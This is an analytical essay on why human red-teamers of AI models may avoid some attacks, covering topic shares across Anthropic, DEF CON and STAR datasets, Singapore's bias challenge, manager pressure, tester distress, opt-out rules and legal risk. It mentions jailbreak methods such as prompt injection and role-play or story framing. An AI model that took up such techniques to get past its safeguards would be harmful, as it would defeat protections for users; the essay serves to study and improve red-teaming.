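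These differences may depend on where the software drew the boundaries between clusters. For requests for help with wrongdoing, the pattern remains when related clusters are combined. The clusters for malicious acts, crime, and drugs and explosives total 45% for Anthropic, 9% for DEF CON and 7% for STAR.

Anthropic and STAR seem to have almost the same share of demographic hate, but adding the two neighbouring clusters on bias and racism brings the shares to 15% for Anthropic and 51% for STAR. The sexual cluster also has a neighbour, labelled as a mixture of advice, text editing and sexual content. Including it raises STAR's share from 1.6% to 6.4%, which moves STAR from well below the user-flagged conversations to slightly above them.

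The label "creative writing, sexually explicit" also covers a whole cluster, and nobody checked that each story in it was explicit. This cluster is the second largest in the Anthropic sample, yet none of the five most common tags that Anthropic's reviewers used was about sex. The 16.3% may therefore include quite a lot of fiction that isn't sexually explicit.

The last column contains only conversations that users complained about, so it doesn't show everything people do when they aren't being observed. Users might flag a bad restaurant recommendation, but they have no reason to flag an explicit story they asked for. Advice and recommendations form the largest cluster, at 30% of the flagged conversations. The column is more useful for showing what red teams missed. Image analysis and software make up 13.5% of the flagged conversations but barely appear in any of the exercises, partly because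 STAR's interface didn't let testers upload documents.

### Why the audience can't be separated out

Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that their comparison uses existing datasets and not "careful experimental variation". The three exercises differed in almost every respect that could matter:

| | Anthropic | DEF CON 31 | STAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | November 2021 to June 2022 | August 2023 | January 2024 |
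| Choice of topic | Free, with a few examples | 21 set challenges | Free within an assigned rule |
| Time | As many sets of five conversations as the tester liked | 50 minutes | No incentive to rush |
| Testers | 324 crowdworkers | 2,244 hackers, students and other visitors | 225 paid recruits |
| Reward | Mostly a fee per set | Points and prizes | Pay for time spent |
| Models | Four types, all Anthropic's | Eight, from different companies | One |
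| Likely audience | Researchers, perhaps the public | Neighbours, judges, officials, reporters | Researchers |

The tasks alone could explain the difference in sexual content. None of the 21 challenges at DEF CON called for sexual content, so a participant who spent ten minutes on an erotic story usually wasted a fifth of the available time. The tasks clearly shaped the other topics too. The bad maths challenge drew 9.5% of all conversations at the event, and the maths cluster makes up 9.2% of the DEF CON sample.

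Two of the challenges did leave the subject open. They asked for any "harmful response" obtained by prompt injection, which means writing a message that overrides the model's instructions. One called for a known technique and the other for a new one. Together they drew 1,321 conversations, or 7.6% of the total, which would be about 294 of the 3,883 dialogues in the sample. If all 74 dialogues in the sexual cluster came from these two challenges, they would make up 25% of the dialogues in which people chose the subject freely, a larger share than in Anthropic's exercise. That assumption is extreme, but the published figures don't rule it out, so they can't show that people at DEF CON were more reluctant to write sexual attacks than Anthropic's crowdworkers were.

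STAR is another reason not to read the table as a measure of embarrassment. Its instructions assured testers that "nothing you say will ever be attributed back to you", yet it has the lowest share in the sexual cluster. The assignments concentrated on hate speech and stereotypes, and most of the dialogues were about those topics.

DEF CON's red-teaming event set a different task in 2024. According to *To Err is AI* (2024), 495 hackers looked for flaws in a single model, OLMo from the Allen Institute for AI, and won cash if they showed that its documentation needed to disclose something new. CSET's *Revisiting AI Red Teaming* (2024) describes this as "less flashy and more procedural" than the prompt-hacking challenges of 2023. Both events drew a conference crowd, but because the tasks differed, there is no reason to expect that testers tried similar topics.

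The choice of models affects what people keep trying, because a tester who gets a result tends to return to the same area. It also affects how the software sorts a conversation, since a dialogue includes the model's replies. If a model turns down a request for an explicit story, the conversation may look more like a refusal than like fiction. At DEF CON, some companies supplied research models with little safety training while others added layers of protection, according to OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* (2024), which reprints the summary of the organisers' report. The cluster for refusals and AI training holds 682 of the DEF CON dialogues. If only a tenth of these were failed attempts at sexual content, the true share of such attempts would be 3.7%, almost double the figure in the table.

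Anthropic's models were an easier target for this sort of request. Almost half of the attacks (17,739) targeted a single large model whose only safety measure was a set of example conversations showing it how to behave. When a model complies with a request for explicit fiction, it writes several paragraphs of it, which makes the dialogue easy to classify.

The 16.3% might also reflect the habits of a handful of people, so it would be risky to treat it as typical of testers who work remotely. In the sample of 3,767, Anthropic's 50 or so most prolific testers would account for about 60 dialogues each. Ten of them who liked writing erotic fiction could have produced the whole cluster. At DEF CON, the time limit stopped anyone from dominating the data to that extent.

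Later testers also had new knowledge to draw on. Anthropic's exercise ended in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT was released and users began trading tricks for getting round chatbots' restrictions. By August 2023, asking a model to play a role or write a story was among the most successful strategies at DEF CON. Anthropic's crowdworkers had probably never heard of this technique, so it would be a mistake to attribute its use at DEF CON to the hackers' boldness or the crowd's encouragement.

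Anthropic's and DEF CON's testers had less distinct audiences than it first appears, and it isn't obvious which group felt more exposed. Anthropic's testers worked remotely but knew that strangers might read their transcripts. DEF CON's participants sat in a crowd, but each had a separate laptop, and at least some appeared in the results under usernames such as "energy-ultracode".

### In person and online in Singapore

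A better comparison would keep the organiser and the subject the same and change only where people sit. Singapore came close to this in late 2024, when its Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) and the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran a challenge on cultural bias twice on the same platform. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) gives these totals:

| | In person | Online |
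|---|---|---|
| Participants | 54, from nine countries | 308, from seven countries |
| Time | Two rounds of two hours | Any time between 9 and 20 December |
| Submissions | 2,209 | 3,104 |
| Accepted | 1,335 (60.4%) | 1,887 (60.8%) |

The in-person participants were experts in fields such as linguistics and sociology, and they had many people to impress. The University of Tokyo's *Event Report* (2024), written by two members of the Japanese team, describes national teams of six, a welcome dinner, sessions in which each country presented its experience, and a prize ceremony that a senior minister opened. IMDA's report lists each team's members by name.

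The two acceptance rates are almost identical, but they are very weak evidence about self-censorship. Testers submitted only responses they had already flagged as biased, and the acceptance rate is the proportion of these that a trained reviewer agreed were biased. If testers avoided an entire category, the rate would stay the same as long as reviewers agreed with them equally often about the rest. It also isn't a success rate in the usual sense, because it excludes attempts that testers considered failures.

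IMDA breaks down submissions by category only for the in-person event. Combining its English and regional-language figures gives 25.8% of submissions for gender bias, 23.1% for bias about geography or national identity, 22.9% for race, religion and ethnicity, 19.3% for socio-economic bias, and 9.0% for challenges specific to one country. Without the same breakdown for online submissions, we can't tell whether people spread their efforts differently when their compatriots weren't sitting beside them.

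Even if IMDA published the missing figures, they would be hard to interpret. The in-person scoring gave bonus points for finding bias in at least four of the five categories, which probably evened out each category's share and may have hidden any reluctance. The online participants had almost two weeks, while the in-person testers had four hours, and could also work in Tamil. The organisers had chosen the in-person testers for their expertise, so any difference might come from knowledge. In both settings, the counts would include only what testers flagged, not their unsuccessful attempts.

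In-person participants submitted far more on average than online ones. Five members of each in-person team attacked while the sixth reviewed, so about 45 people produced the 2,209 submissions, or 49 each. The online participants averaged 10. In Diehl and Stroebe's brainstorming experiments, by contrast, an audience cut output by almost half. The difference here is poor evidence against their result, because the experts had travelled to Singapore to spend a whole day on the task, while an online participant could log in for ten minutes and leave. But it shows that people can produce a great deal of offensive material in front of colleagues, at least when the organisers have asked for it and keep score.

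The task was also unusually mild. IMDA told testers to imitate ordinary users and avoid hacking tricks, so they typically asked questions such as which of two cities had richer people, or what to do about a colleague who might soon be pregnant. These questions are less embarrassing to type than a request for a racist joke, so the results may not apply to more offensive subjects.

IMDA notes that religious bias came up less often in the Chinese results and that the Chinese participants had given religion a low priority in the workshops beforehand. They may have considered other biases more important. As members of a national delegation at an event run by a foreign government, they might also have avoided a politically sensitive subject. There is no evidence of such self-censorship, but the count would be low in either case.

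### More recent exercises and unused data

Nobody seems to have published counts by category from a 2025 or 2026 exercise in which testers chose freely among many kinds of harm. In *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025), 48 master's students in Rome held 1,364 adversarial conversations in two-hour sessions, but the organisers divided them into groups and assigned each group an area, such as attacks on data. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, 20 participants made 82 attempts, all about stereotypes, and 52 succeeded. Counts from either exercise would mostly reflect what the organisers had asked for.

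*The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming* (2025) analyses a much larger dataset from Crucible, an online platform where anyone can attempt preset security challenges. Half of the users tried no more than two challenges, while a few made thousands of attempts. A few prolific testers also made a large share of the attacks in Anthropic's data, so this pattern isn't limited to one crowdwork site.

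The Crucible data also show how a time limit could distort coverage. Users who solved a challenge took a median of 22 minutes, and those who failed spent 42 minutes on it. At that pace, someone with a 50-minute slot would have time for about two successes or one failure, and so would have a good reason to avoid anything that looks hard, regardless of who is watching. The easiest Crucible challenge had a success rate of 28% per submission and the hardest 0.03%, so misjudging difficulty would waste a lot of time.

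The DEF CON dataset is available, so researchers could sort its 1,321 open-ended conversations by topic and compare them with Anthropic's attacks. Because testers in both settings chose what harm to pursue, this comparison would remove much of the confounding by task. It still wouldn't separate the effect of the audience from the effects of the time limit, the prizes and the newer models.

Anthropic's public data might also allow a comparison within a single exercise. Each attack is labeled with an arbitrary number for the tester and whether that person came from Upwork, a freelancing site, or Amazon's Mechanical Turk. The researchers had a closer relationship with the 17 Upwork testers, some of whom later joined them in a shared chat channel to review conversations. If being known to the researchers makes people cautious, the Upwork testers might have chosen milder topics than the 307 from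 Mechanical Turk. But the Upwork testers were also paid by the hour instead of per set of attacks, so they had less reason to mass-produce insults from a template. That difference in pay could by itself explain a milder mix of topics.

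## Pressure from managers and colleagues

In Anthropic's early exercise, a crowdworker who annoyed the researchers risked little more than a small fee. A professional tester has more to lose, because the log's readers may include the manager who decides on promotions and the engineers whose mistakes the attacks expose.

### How an employer becomes an audience

The four conditions that Blair and colleagues set out for distorted survey answers are easy to meet at work. The employer usually owns the system that stores the attacks, so a tester can assume that someone will read them. After a serious finding, engineers may have to redo their work and a product manager may miss a launch date, so the tester can guess which result they would prefer. If one of them also has a say in the tester's pay or next contract, an unwelcome finding can cost the tester money.

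What a tester avoids may depend on which manager or colleague the tester worries about. A supervisor who reads every log but loses nothing from a finding might object to attacks that look obscene or pointless, so a tester worried about that supervisor would try fewer attacks in the offensive categories. A product manager who never opens the log won't notice obscenity but will notice a flaw that takes three months to fix, and worrying about that reaction would lead the tester to try fewer attacks on whatever is hard to fix.

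Gillespie and colleagues point out that salaried testers have job security but may be unable to refuse a red-teaming request. Companies often reward outside experts with prestige, free use of the model or job opportunities instead of money. An expert who hopes to work for the company has a reason to be agreeable.

### Interviews with 17 practitioners in China

The most detailed evidence on managers comes from *Organization Matters*, for which Bixuan Ren, EunJeong Cheon and Jianghui Li interviewed 17 people in China. They recruited participants on LinkedIn, X, WeChat and Discord, then asked them to suggest others (snowball sampling). Five participants were testers inside tech companies, three were engineers who also did red-teaming, and five were university researchers. The others were a product manager, an outside expert on crisis management, and two testers at firms that sell red-teaming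 services. Only two of the 17 were women, and more than half had under a year of experience.

The interviews were held online and mostly lasted about 45 minutes. The researchers asked about daily work, testing strategies, dealings with other departments and reactions to harmful content. Two people then labelled passages in the transcripts by theme, settled disagreements by discussion, and ended up with 266 labels in 31 groups. The study wasn't designed to measure self-censorship, and it relied on what people said, without logs to check it against.

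The two outsourced testers, whom the paper calls P7 and P8, gave the clearest accounts of pressure. P7's boss implied at the start of a test that the team shouldn't be "that harsh" to the defenders. By the fifth day, the boss was hinting that the team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. P7 added that defenders usually outnumber attackers, which puts social pressure on the attackers. On one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers.

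P8's team tested weather prediction software. The testers first got it to produce fake reports of weather disasters with some entertaining details, which the leaders thought might help promote the product on social media. The testers then found a way into the underlying system and paused the sensors linked to the AI. The leaders were furious and ordered them to stop the attacks. According to P8, the defenders had no way to fix the flaw, which was in the system's architecture.

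P8's leaders didn't object to an attack involving a false disaster warning, which could cause a panic, but saw it as free publicity. They lost patience when the testers found a problem that sounds less serious but would be very expensive to repair. If other managers react like this, their pressure will distort coverage differently than embarrassment does, and a team could be comfortable testing for hate speech but avoid testing the system's foundations.

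Neither account shows that an attack went untried. P8's team had already found the weakness when the order came, so the order could only have prevented later attempts. Obeying an order is also different from self-censorship, because the manager makes the decision openly. P7's case is closer to self-censorship, because his boss left the testers to work out how much to hold back. They could have let the defenders win by skipping an attack, giving up after the first refusal, or describing a serious failure as minor. But P7 didn't name anything the team left out. He recalled that his team began leading the exercises after it started using ChatGPT to mass-produce misinformation for its attacks, so the pressure evidently didn't make the team timid in everything it did.

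Another participant, an engineer who tested an app for trying on clothes and make-up virtually, described a milder conflict. The app's early results didn't meet Apple's App Store requirements, which put the team under a lot of pressure. Her colleagues joked that the product director and the red team were always on opposing sides. She didn't report that anyone asked her to test less rigorously.

### Keyword lists and advice to be original

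Managers can also restrict testing before it begins. One participant worked for a social media platform whose AI writes comments under users' posts. He and three colleagues divided up a list of banned keywords, and their discussions didn't go beyond the list. The crisis expert, who tested a government chatbot, had a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet. His job was to write prompts that might get the chatbot to use those terms.

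This limits the scope of testing, and the testers may have had no other attacks in mind. It can still leave a large gap, because an AI can bully someone or give dangerous advice without using a banned word. A tester at an e-commerce company gave a reason a firm might settle for so little. She said regulators go after the worst offenders, so her company aimed to be the second least compliant.

A list does help with coverage, because nobody can quietly skip the embarrassing terms if the manager checks that the team has tried every one.

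The crisis expert also recalled a manager who told testers to use their imagination, because engineers would already have fixed any attack that someone had described online. The advice saves time if the engineers have fixed it, but otherwise the team will miss an attack that any user can copy from a website.

A university researcher in the study thought that working closely with developers makes testers less creative. The testers know how the developers trained the model, so they look for faults along the same lines and could miss others.

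### How far to trust the interviews

Only P7 and P8 described pressure to go easy on the defenders, and 17 people are too few to estimate how common it is. Snowball sampling also tends to recruit people who know each other. Two participants both tested for race and religion bias in teams of eight, so they may well have been colleagues. China's rules on online content probably make keyword testing more common there than elsewhere, although launch dates and costly repairs exist everywhere.

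The interviews are also open to social desirability bias. A story in which managers stopped attacks because they were too effective makes the tester look good, and nobody interviewed the managers. Testers may also have kept the worst cases to themselves to protect their jobs. Both accounts came from outsourced testers, which may not be a coincidence. Their firms could have been anxious to please the client, or the testers could have felt freer to complain about a company that didn't employ them.

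### Who tests for pornography

The study gives a detailed case for only one category, AI-generated pornography, and that case comes almost entirely from the e-commerce tester, one of the two women. When she joined, most people doing this work were men. The man who had introduced her to the job told her that looking at the material had affected his sex life, and he resigned. When other men voiced discomfort, managers moved them or they left. The managers saw women as more "stable" and less likely to quit, and eventually women did all the pornography testing.

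She also said that when someone presented this material to the team, the room felt slightly uncomfortable if the presenter was a man and "much more normal" if it was a woman. Ren, Cheon and Li write that people often dismissed men's concerns about this as cultural misunderstandings. The only support they quote is a male university researcher's remark that generative AI comes from Western countries, where people see women as more open about sexual content.

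This is reasonable evidence, from one workplace, that discomfort and gender affected who did the work, but much weaker evidence that they affected which attacks people tried. Women took over from the men, so the category was still tested, and nobody reported whether the number or variety of attempts changed. Some of the work in this category was labelling images to train software, so a man who left wasn't necessarily refusing to write attacks.

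The case suggests two ways attacks or findings could go missing. A man who expects his results to make colleagues uncomfortable might present a milder example, or leave pornography out of the meeting. The log would then contain a failure that his colleagues never hear about. If admitting discomfort gets people moved off the team, testers who want to keep their jobs also have a reason to hide it. They might quietly avoid the worst material, which a manager would notice less easily than a resignation.

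Concern for colleagues can also inhibit a tester, even when no one disapproves. Some participants felt they were contributing to the mental harm the work did to their teammates. A tester who feels this way might keep a disturbing result private to protect them.

### Contractors under supervision

Nobody seems to have published a study of how monitoring affects contract red-teamers. The closest evidence comes from other people who handle data for AI and social media companies.

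*Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025) reports a survey of such workers. Of the 67 who described where they worked, 37 worked only on site and three worked entirely from home. The paper argues that working on site makes close physical surveillance easier. Seven of 63 respondents had no contract. *Auditing African Content Moderators' Working Conditions* (2026) examines the contracts of people who review harmful posts. It describes strict accuracy targets for workers who were unsure whether their contracts would be renewed. One worker at the outsourcing company Sama had a contract renewed for a single week.

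A red-teamer on a one-week contract would have a strong reason to avoid annoying a supervisor, but it is harder to predict which attacks they would avoid as a result. A content moderator's supervisor can check each decision against a rulebook, but no such standard exists for choosing attacks, so testers would have to guess what the supervisor likes.

### Outside evaluators who need the developer

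Developers also invite independent organisations to test their models, often before release. These evaluators need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) warns that they may feel implicit pressure to avoid findings that could lead them to lose access to future models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) adds that evaluators may soften their findings if they depend on the developer for more work or become close to its staff.

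Such closeness is likely in a small field. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, note that the pool of qualified evaluators is small and overlaps heavily with the staff of the leading AI companies. These companies also largely control what is evaluated, who evaluates it, who pays and what becomes public. The arguments in all three papers are based on incentives, and none of the papers documents a case of an evaluator leaving out an attack.

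OpenAI has published some of its terms for outside assessors in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Assessors sign non-disclosure agreements, and OpenAI reviews and approves what they publish about their assessments. The company says it offers to pay all of them and never makes payment depend on the results. This removes the most obvious reason to go easy on a model, although an assessor may still want to be invited back.

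OpenAI has also given evaluators "zero-data retention where needed", meaning it doesn't keep their data. This could affect self-censorship more than the rules on publication do, because the developer can't later read prompts it hasn't stored. The tester's own employer may still keep a copy.

Some evaluators are starting to work inside AI companies. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that the consulting firm would red-team models from within, with access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic is paying Accenture, but Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic would prefer pooled or government funding. A month later, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced similar access for METR, a non-profit that will publish the results of its risk assessments.

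The developers worry that people with this much access could take trade secrets to a rival. Citing an anonymous source, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) describes two precautions under discussion. The developer's employees might watch the evaluators work, and evaluators might not be allowed to work inside two companies at once. Watching would recreate the one-way mirror from Diehl and Stroebe's brainstorming experiment, except that the observers would have a stake in the result. Exclusivity would make evaluators more dependent on a single developer.

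Professional evaluators may be less easily inhibited than psychology students. If their organisation publishes its findings, they also have a second audience, and the organisation builds its reputation by catching what the developer missed. This gives evaluators a good reason to attack hard, but it may also lead them to favour dramatic failures over mundane ones.

### When managers should direct the testing

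Testing time is scarce, and a manager may know things testers don't, such as what customers use the product for and which complaints recur. Gillespie and colleagues quote OpenAI's description of its method, which starts with a hypothesis about "which areas may be the highest risk" and adjusts as results arrive.

This approach can work much better than spreading attempts evenly, if the manager picks the right category. Suppose a team divides 1,000 attempts equally among 20 categories, and 1% of attacks succeed in each. The team has a 39% chance of finding at least one failure in any given category. If the manager instead assigns 300 of the attempts to the category that would do the most damage and spreads the rest evenly, the chance in that category rises to 95%, while the chance in each of the other 19 falls to 31%.

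The same authority lets a manager steer testers towards areas where failures would be easy to fix, and the log might look much the same. There can also be good reasons to stop an attack. Someone had to intervene if P8's team was switching off sensors that real forecasts relied on.

It helps if managers give such instructions in writing, because a hint to let the defenders win leaves no record. A written order to leave the architecture alone can go into the final report as a limit on scope, so that readers know nobody has cleared that part of the system. Kalkar and colleagues recommend recording evaluators' requests for more information and the reasons for them, and listing in the final report whatever the evaluators couldn't assess. Companies could do the same whenever a manager calls off an attack.

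## Discomfort, opt-out rules and fear of the law

A tester who works alone and expects no colleague to read the log may still leave out some attacks because typing them can feel wrong even in private. Similarly, Blair and colleagues describe how people can distort their survey answers to satisfy their own conscience. The tester may also worry about losing an account, being sued or breaking the law.

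### Writing abuse and reading it

Red-teamers have to write abuse themselves, while content moderators read what others have written. A tester checking for racist output might adopt the outlook and coded language of a white supremacist, read the chatbot's reply, and reword the request to get something worse. Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2025), in *When Testing AI Tests Us*, call this "interactional labor". They argue that actively taking part can cause a kind of psychological harm that reading alone doesn't.

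One such harm is moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow when someone does, fails to prevent or witnesses something that violates their deepest moral beliefs. Psychologists developed the term in work on war veterans. A tester with moral injury starts to believe that an attack they wrote is a sign of bad character, regardless of what anyone else thinks. This differs from embarrassment, where the tester worries that a reader will see the attack that way.

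Pendse and colleagues argue mostly by comparison with other occupations and took no measurements of their own. American veterans who had killed in combat showed more symptoms of post-traumatic stress than other veterans, even after researchers allowed for how much violence the veterans had seen. Slaughterhouse workers have higher rates of depression and anxiety. These comparisons are weak because soldiers and slaughterhouse workers kill, whereas a tester who insults a chatbot hurts nobody.

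A virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment comes closer. Participants gave electric shocks of rising voltage to a computer-generated woman whenever she got a memory question wrong. They knew she wasn't real but still showed physical signs of stress. The signs were weaker but measurable when she communicated only by text, as many chatbots do.

Red-teamers described guilt, poor sleep and intrusive thoughts in research by Zhang and colleagues, which Pendse and colleagues cite. They felt worse about themselves the better they did the job, which gives them a reason to abandon an attack just as it starts to work. None of these studies counted attacks, so it is an inference that distress leads testers to avoid some of them. Moderators, however, often become emotionally numb to disturbing material over time, and a numb tester might try more attacks but be slower to notice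 a harmful reply.

Actors who play violent or traumatised characters have a similar problem, and some use routines to leave the part behind. They may do things that remind them who they are outside the role, called "de-roling", or discuss with others how it felt to play it, called "debriefing". Pendse and colleagues suggest red-teamers could keep a separate computer profile or alias for attacks, and meet regularly to talk about how the attacks felt as well as which ones worked. They think looking after testers could also make them more inventive, but nobody has tested this yet.

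### A before-and-after study in South Korea

*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* did measure testers' distress. Many people in South Korea look down on graduates of universities outside the Seoul area, and this stereotype affects hiring, dating and marriage. The researchers recruited people targeted by the stereotype and asked them to make chatbots express it.

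The recruitment posts warned that the material might be offensive, and 117 people expressed interest. The researchers excluded seven who reported symptoms such as hypervigilance or disturbed sleep on a trauma questionnaire, and gave them information about counselling. They selected 20 participants, who each had 45 minutes to attack a chatbot in an online session and filled in questionnaires immediately before and after.

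| Measure | Change after the task | Effect size | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Esteem for one's own group | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Personal self-esteem | No reliable change | | 0.241 |
| Positive emotions | No reliable change | | 0.708 |

(The effect size is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes. The p-value is the probability of a change at least this large if the true average change were zero.)

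The rises in distress and negative emotions are too large to attribute to chance. The fall in group esteem (p = 0.049) is much less certain, because the researchers made ten such comparisons, including four on parts of the group-esteem questionnaire. With ten comparisons, one p-value that low isn't surprising even if nothing has changed.

The study had no control group, so it can't show how much of the distress came from the stereotype. Participants rated the effort at 8.4 out of 10, and any difficult, frustrating 45-minute task might put people in a worse mood. They filled in the second questionnaire before a meditation break and a debriefing, and the researchers didn't follow up later, so it's unknown how long the effect lasted.

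In the interviews, one participant said she felt hesitant about writing prompts to provoke discrimination, which conflicted with her values, and guilty about pretending to have had other people's experiences. Another, whose attacks all failed, felt ashamed of trying to get the chatbot to agree that he was inferior. Several suspected that the chatbot was repeating what other people privately thought of them. Five of the 20 had reactions worrying enough for the researchers to recommend follow-up support, although nobody reported lasting distress.

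Participants also described benefits. Some took pride in a successful attack even though the answer hurt them. Many said they had become more critical of chatbots' answers, or felt they were protecting others from the same stereotype. Most were keen to take part again, and 14 said 45 minutes was too short.

Discomfort doesn't always reduce the number of attacks. The participant who hesitated made at least seven, compared with an average of 4.1. But she is only one person, and she had already agreed to work on this topic after a clear warning. The study can't show how many people would have avoided the topic if they could have chosen another, or how many saw the warning and never applied.

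### The right to decline a topic

The Korean participants could stop at any time and still receive full pay. Only one did, ten minutes early, which reduced the exercise's total testing time by about 1%. An opt-out rule can therefore have little effect on testing time when testers know the topic in advance and have chosen to work on it.

Anthropic's early exercise gave testers more choice over topics. Ganguli and colleagues worried that the work could harm testers, so they read the literature on content moderation and interviewed professionals in the field. They then warned testers about sensitive content and encouraged them to choose topics within their own risk tolerance, instead of directing them to specific sensitive subjects. In surveys and informal feedback, testers said they enjoyed the task and reported no significant negative emotions.

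This could be because the rule worked, but it could also be because people who disliked the task left early and did few attacks. If the rule did work, it was presumably because testers could skip whatever would have upset them. The topic counts can't show how much they skipped, because nobody asked them to list what they had avoided.

The ethical case for letting testers decline topics is strong. Testers know things about their own lives that an organiser doesn't and has no right to ask about. An abuse survivor shouldn't have to disclose the abuse to a manager to avoid writing about it. General consent at the start isn't enough, because people may not know how a topic will affect them until they try it.

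Opt-outs can leave large gaps, though, because many people may want to avoid the same topics. Suppose 20 testers make 50 attempts between them in a category where 5% of attacks succeed. They have a 92% chance of finding at least one failure. If 12 of them quietly work on something else, only 20 attempts remain and the chance falls to 64%.

Forcing the 12 to take part would help less than it seems to. They could submit mild attacks, and if only 1% of those succeeded, the team's chance of at least one success would be 73%. The log would still show all 50 attempts, so the organiser would have no reason to suspect a problem. Having the eight willing testers make all 50 attempts brings the chance back to 92%, if they are as skilled as the people they replace.

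### Recording and reassigning declined topics

An organiser can reassign a topic only after learning that someone has declined it. A simple way to find out is to give testers a list of categories before they start and let them mark any they don't want, without giving a reason. The organiser then counts the willing testers in each category and reassigns the declined work to them. If there are too few, the organiser can recruit more people or use automated attacks. If that fails too, the organiser can note in the final report that the category went largely untested.

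Feffer and colleagues want every report to list untested risk areas, and that list could then include categories that most testers openly declined. Readers could also use the record to sometimes tell unwillingness from ignorance, which they can't do with an ordinary log. The record will still be incomplete, because a tester may accept a category and then avoid the worst attacks in it, or find it unbearable halfway through. Testers therefore need to be able to change their answers later.

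Testers might be reluctant to mark a box that their manager can see, particularly in workplaces like the one in China where men who voiced discomfort about pornography were moved to other work. Similarly, Pendse and colleagues note that many content moderators didn't feel comfortable using their employers' counsellors, partly because they feared the counsellors would report back. It would be safer for someone outside the tester's chain of command to keep the list and pass on only the totals, though in a team of four even the totals could reveal who had declined.

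Reassignment also shifts the burden onto the remaining testers. In the example, each of the eight willing testers makes about six attempts in the unpleasant category instead of two or three. This is manageable for an afternoon, but less so for the same eight people every week for a year. Drawing on advice for social workers, Pendse and colleagues recommend giving each red-teamer a varied mix of projects. A cap on how much time anyone spends in one category would serve a similar purpose, and would make it obvious if the organiser ran out of willing testers.

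Testers who lose money by declining a topic aren't really free to decline, so organisers should offer them other work at the same rate. Some may then decline topics that are merely tedious, but that seems a minor drawback compared with the benefit of knowing which categories lack willing testers.

### When the attack would be a crime

A tester who avoids an attack because they think it is illegal may be right about the law. In that case, the organiser should treat the attack as out of scope and not encourage the tester to try it. If the tester is wrong and the attack is lawful, good legal advice can remove the fear. Sometimes even lawyers aren't sure, and cautious testers may then avoid an entire subject because part of it is legally risky, leaving the lawful part untested.

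Testers' fear of the law is most clearly justified for child sexual abuse material. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* confirms that creating, possessing or distributing such images is already illegal in the UK, even if they are AI-generated. A safety tester who deliberately got a model to produce one could therefore commit a serious offence, even if the aim was to prevent others from doing so. As a result, according to a memorandum published by the UK Parliament, developers can't identify when their safeguards fail or check whether their fixes work.

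The same law also offers an example of an unfounded fear. It creates a new offence of making, possessing or supplying a tool made or adapted for producing these images, with a maximum sentence of five years. A developer might worry that this covers any general-purpose image model that someone could misuse. The factsheet says that the offence targets people who optimise models for abuse and won't criminalise AI developers. (The offence had not yet come into force in August 2026.)

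Section 111 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, also lets the government make regulations that give a legal defence to people it has authorised to test technology. The tests must aim to find out whether the technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or whether someone could use it to do so. The original bill covered only tests related to child abuse image generators. *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* (Hanson, 2025) describes the amendments that extended the proposed defence to tests related to extreme pornography and non-consensual intimate images.

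Section 111 protects a tester only once the government has made the regulations, which it doesn't seem to have done yet, and has authorised that tester. Until then, a British tester who won't try to generate illegal images is right to refuse. The regulations could also set conditions and fees, and make breaking a condition an offence punishable by a fine. Vague conditions could leave authorised testers almost as cautious as before.

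*Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* (Gullon-Scott, 2026) contrasts British and American law on such images. A company with testers in both countries can't assume that legal advice for one group applies to the other.

The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors shouldn't charge people for good-faith security research. But the policy defines this as testing for, investigating or correcting a security flaw, so it gives little reassurance to someone checking whether a model will produce illegal images. It also only guides prosecutors and doesn't change the underlying laws. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) recommended that governments give clear guidance on testing for illegal content and, where appropriate, legal protection. They thought guaranteed protection from criminal charges might need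 new legislation.

The industry was still asking for clearer rules in July 2026. In *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), the Technology Coalition, an association of technology companies, asks policymakers for legal conditions that allow "clearly defined and robust safety testing". In the meantime, it advises companies to use lawful substitutes for anything they can't test directly, with help from lawyers and child-safety specialists, and acknowledges that this limits what testing can reveal. A model that resists every lawful substitute might still fail against the attacks that can't be tested directly, so a report should distinguish substitute tests from direct ones and avoid listing the whole category as tested.

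Even a lawful test can produce illegal material by accident. Companies must report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, the American clearing house for such reports, or to the relevant authority elsewhere. A tester who doesn't know this procedure might panic, delete the output and avoid the subject afterwards. The Technology Coalition recommends setting up a reporting procedure in advance, and has created a standard form that explains that the material came from a test and that there is no suspect or victim in the usual sense.

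Companies may have their own reason to avoid the subject, because a high number of reported failures looks bad. If the public and regulators look only at that number, a company can improve its reputation by testing less. The Technology Coalition warns that this could discourage thorough testing.

### Account bans and lawsuits

Most other legal fears concern the company that owns the model. In-house testers and invited experts have its permission, but many researchers test released models without an invitation. When Longpre and colleagues wrote their proposal in March 2024, the leading companies' terms of service prohibited much of this work, including attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. The terms allowed a company to close a researcher's account without giving a reason, or to take legal action.

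The fear of losing an account was well founded. Longpre and colleagues knew of cases in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. Midjourney, which makes an image generator, repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its model copied existing images. In its terms, the company warned users who knowingly infringed someone's copyright and cost it money that "we're going to come find You". For many researchers, a ban also ends other projects that depend on the same account, so they can lose far more from one risky test than they would gain from it.

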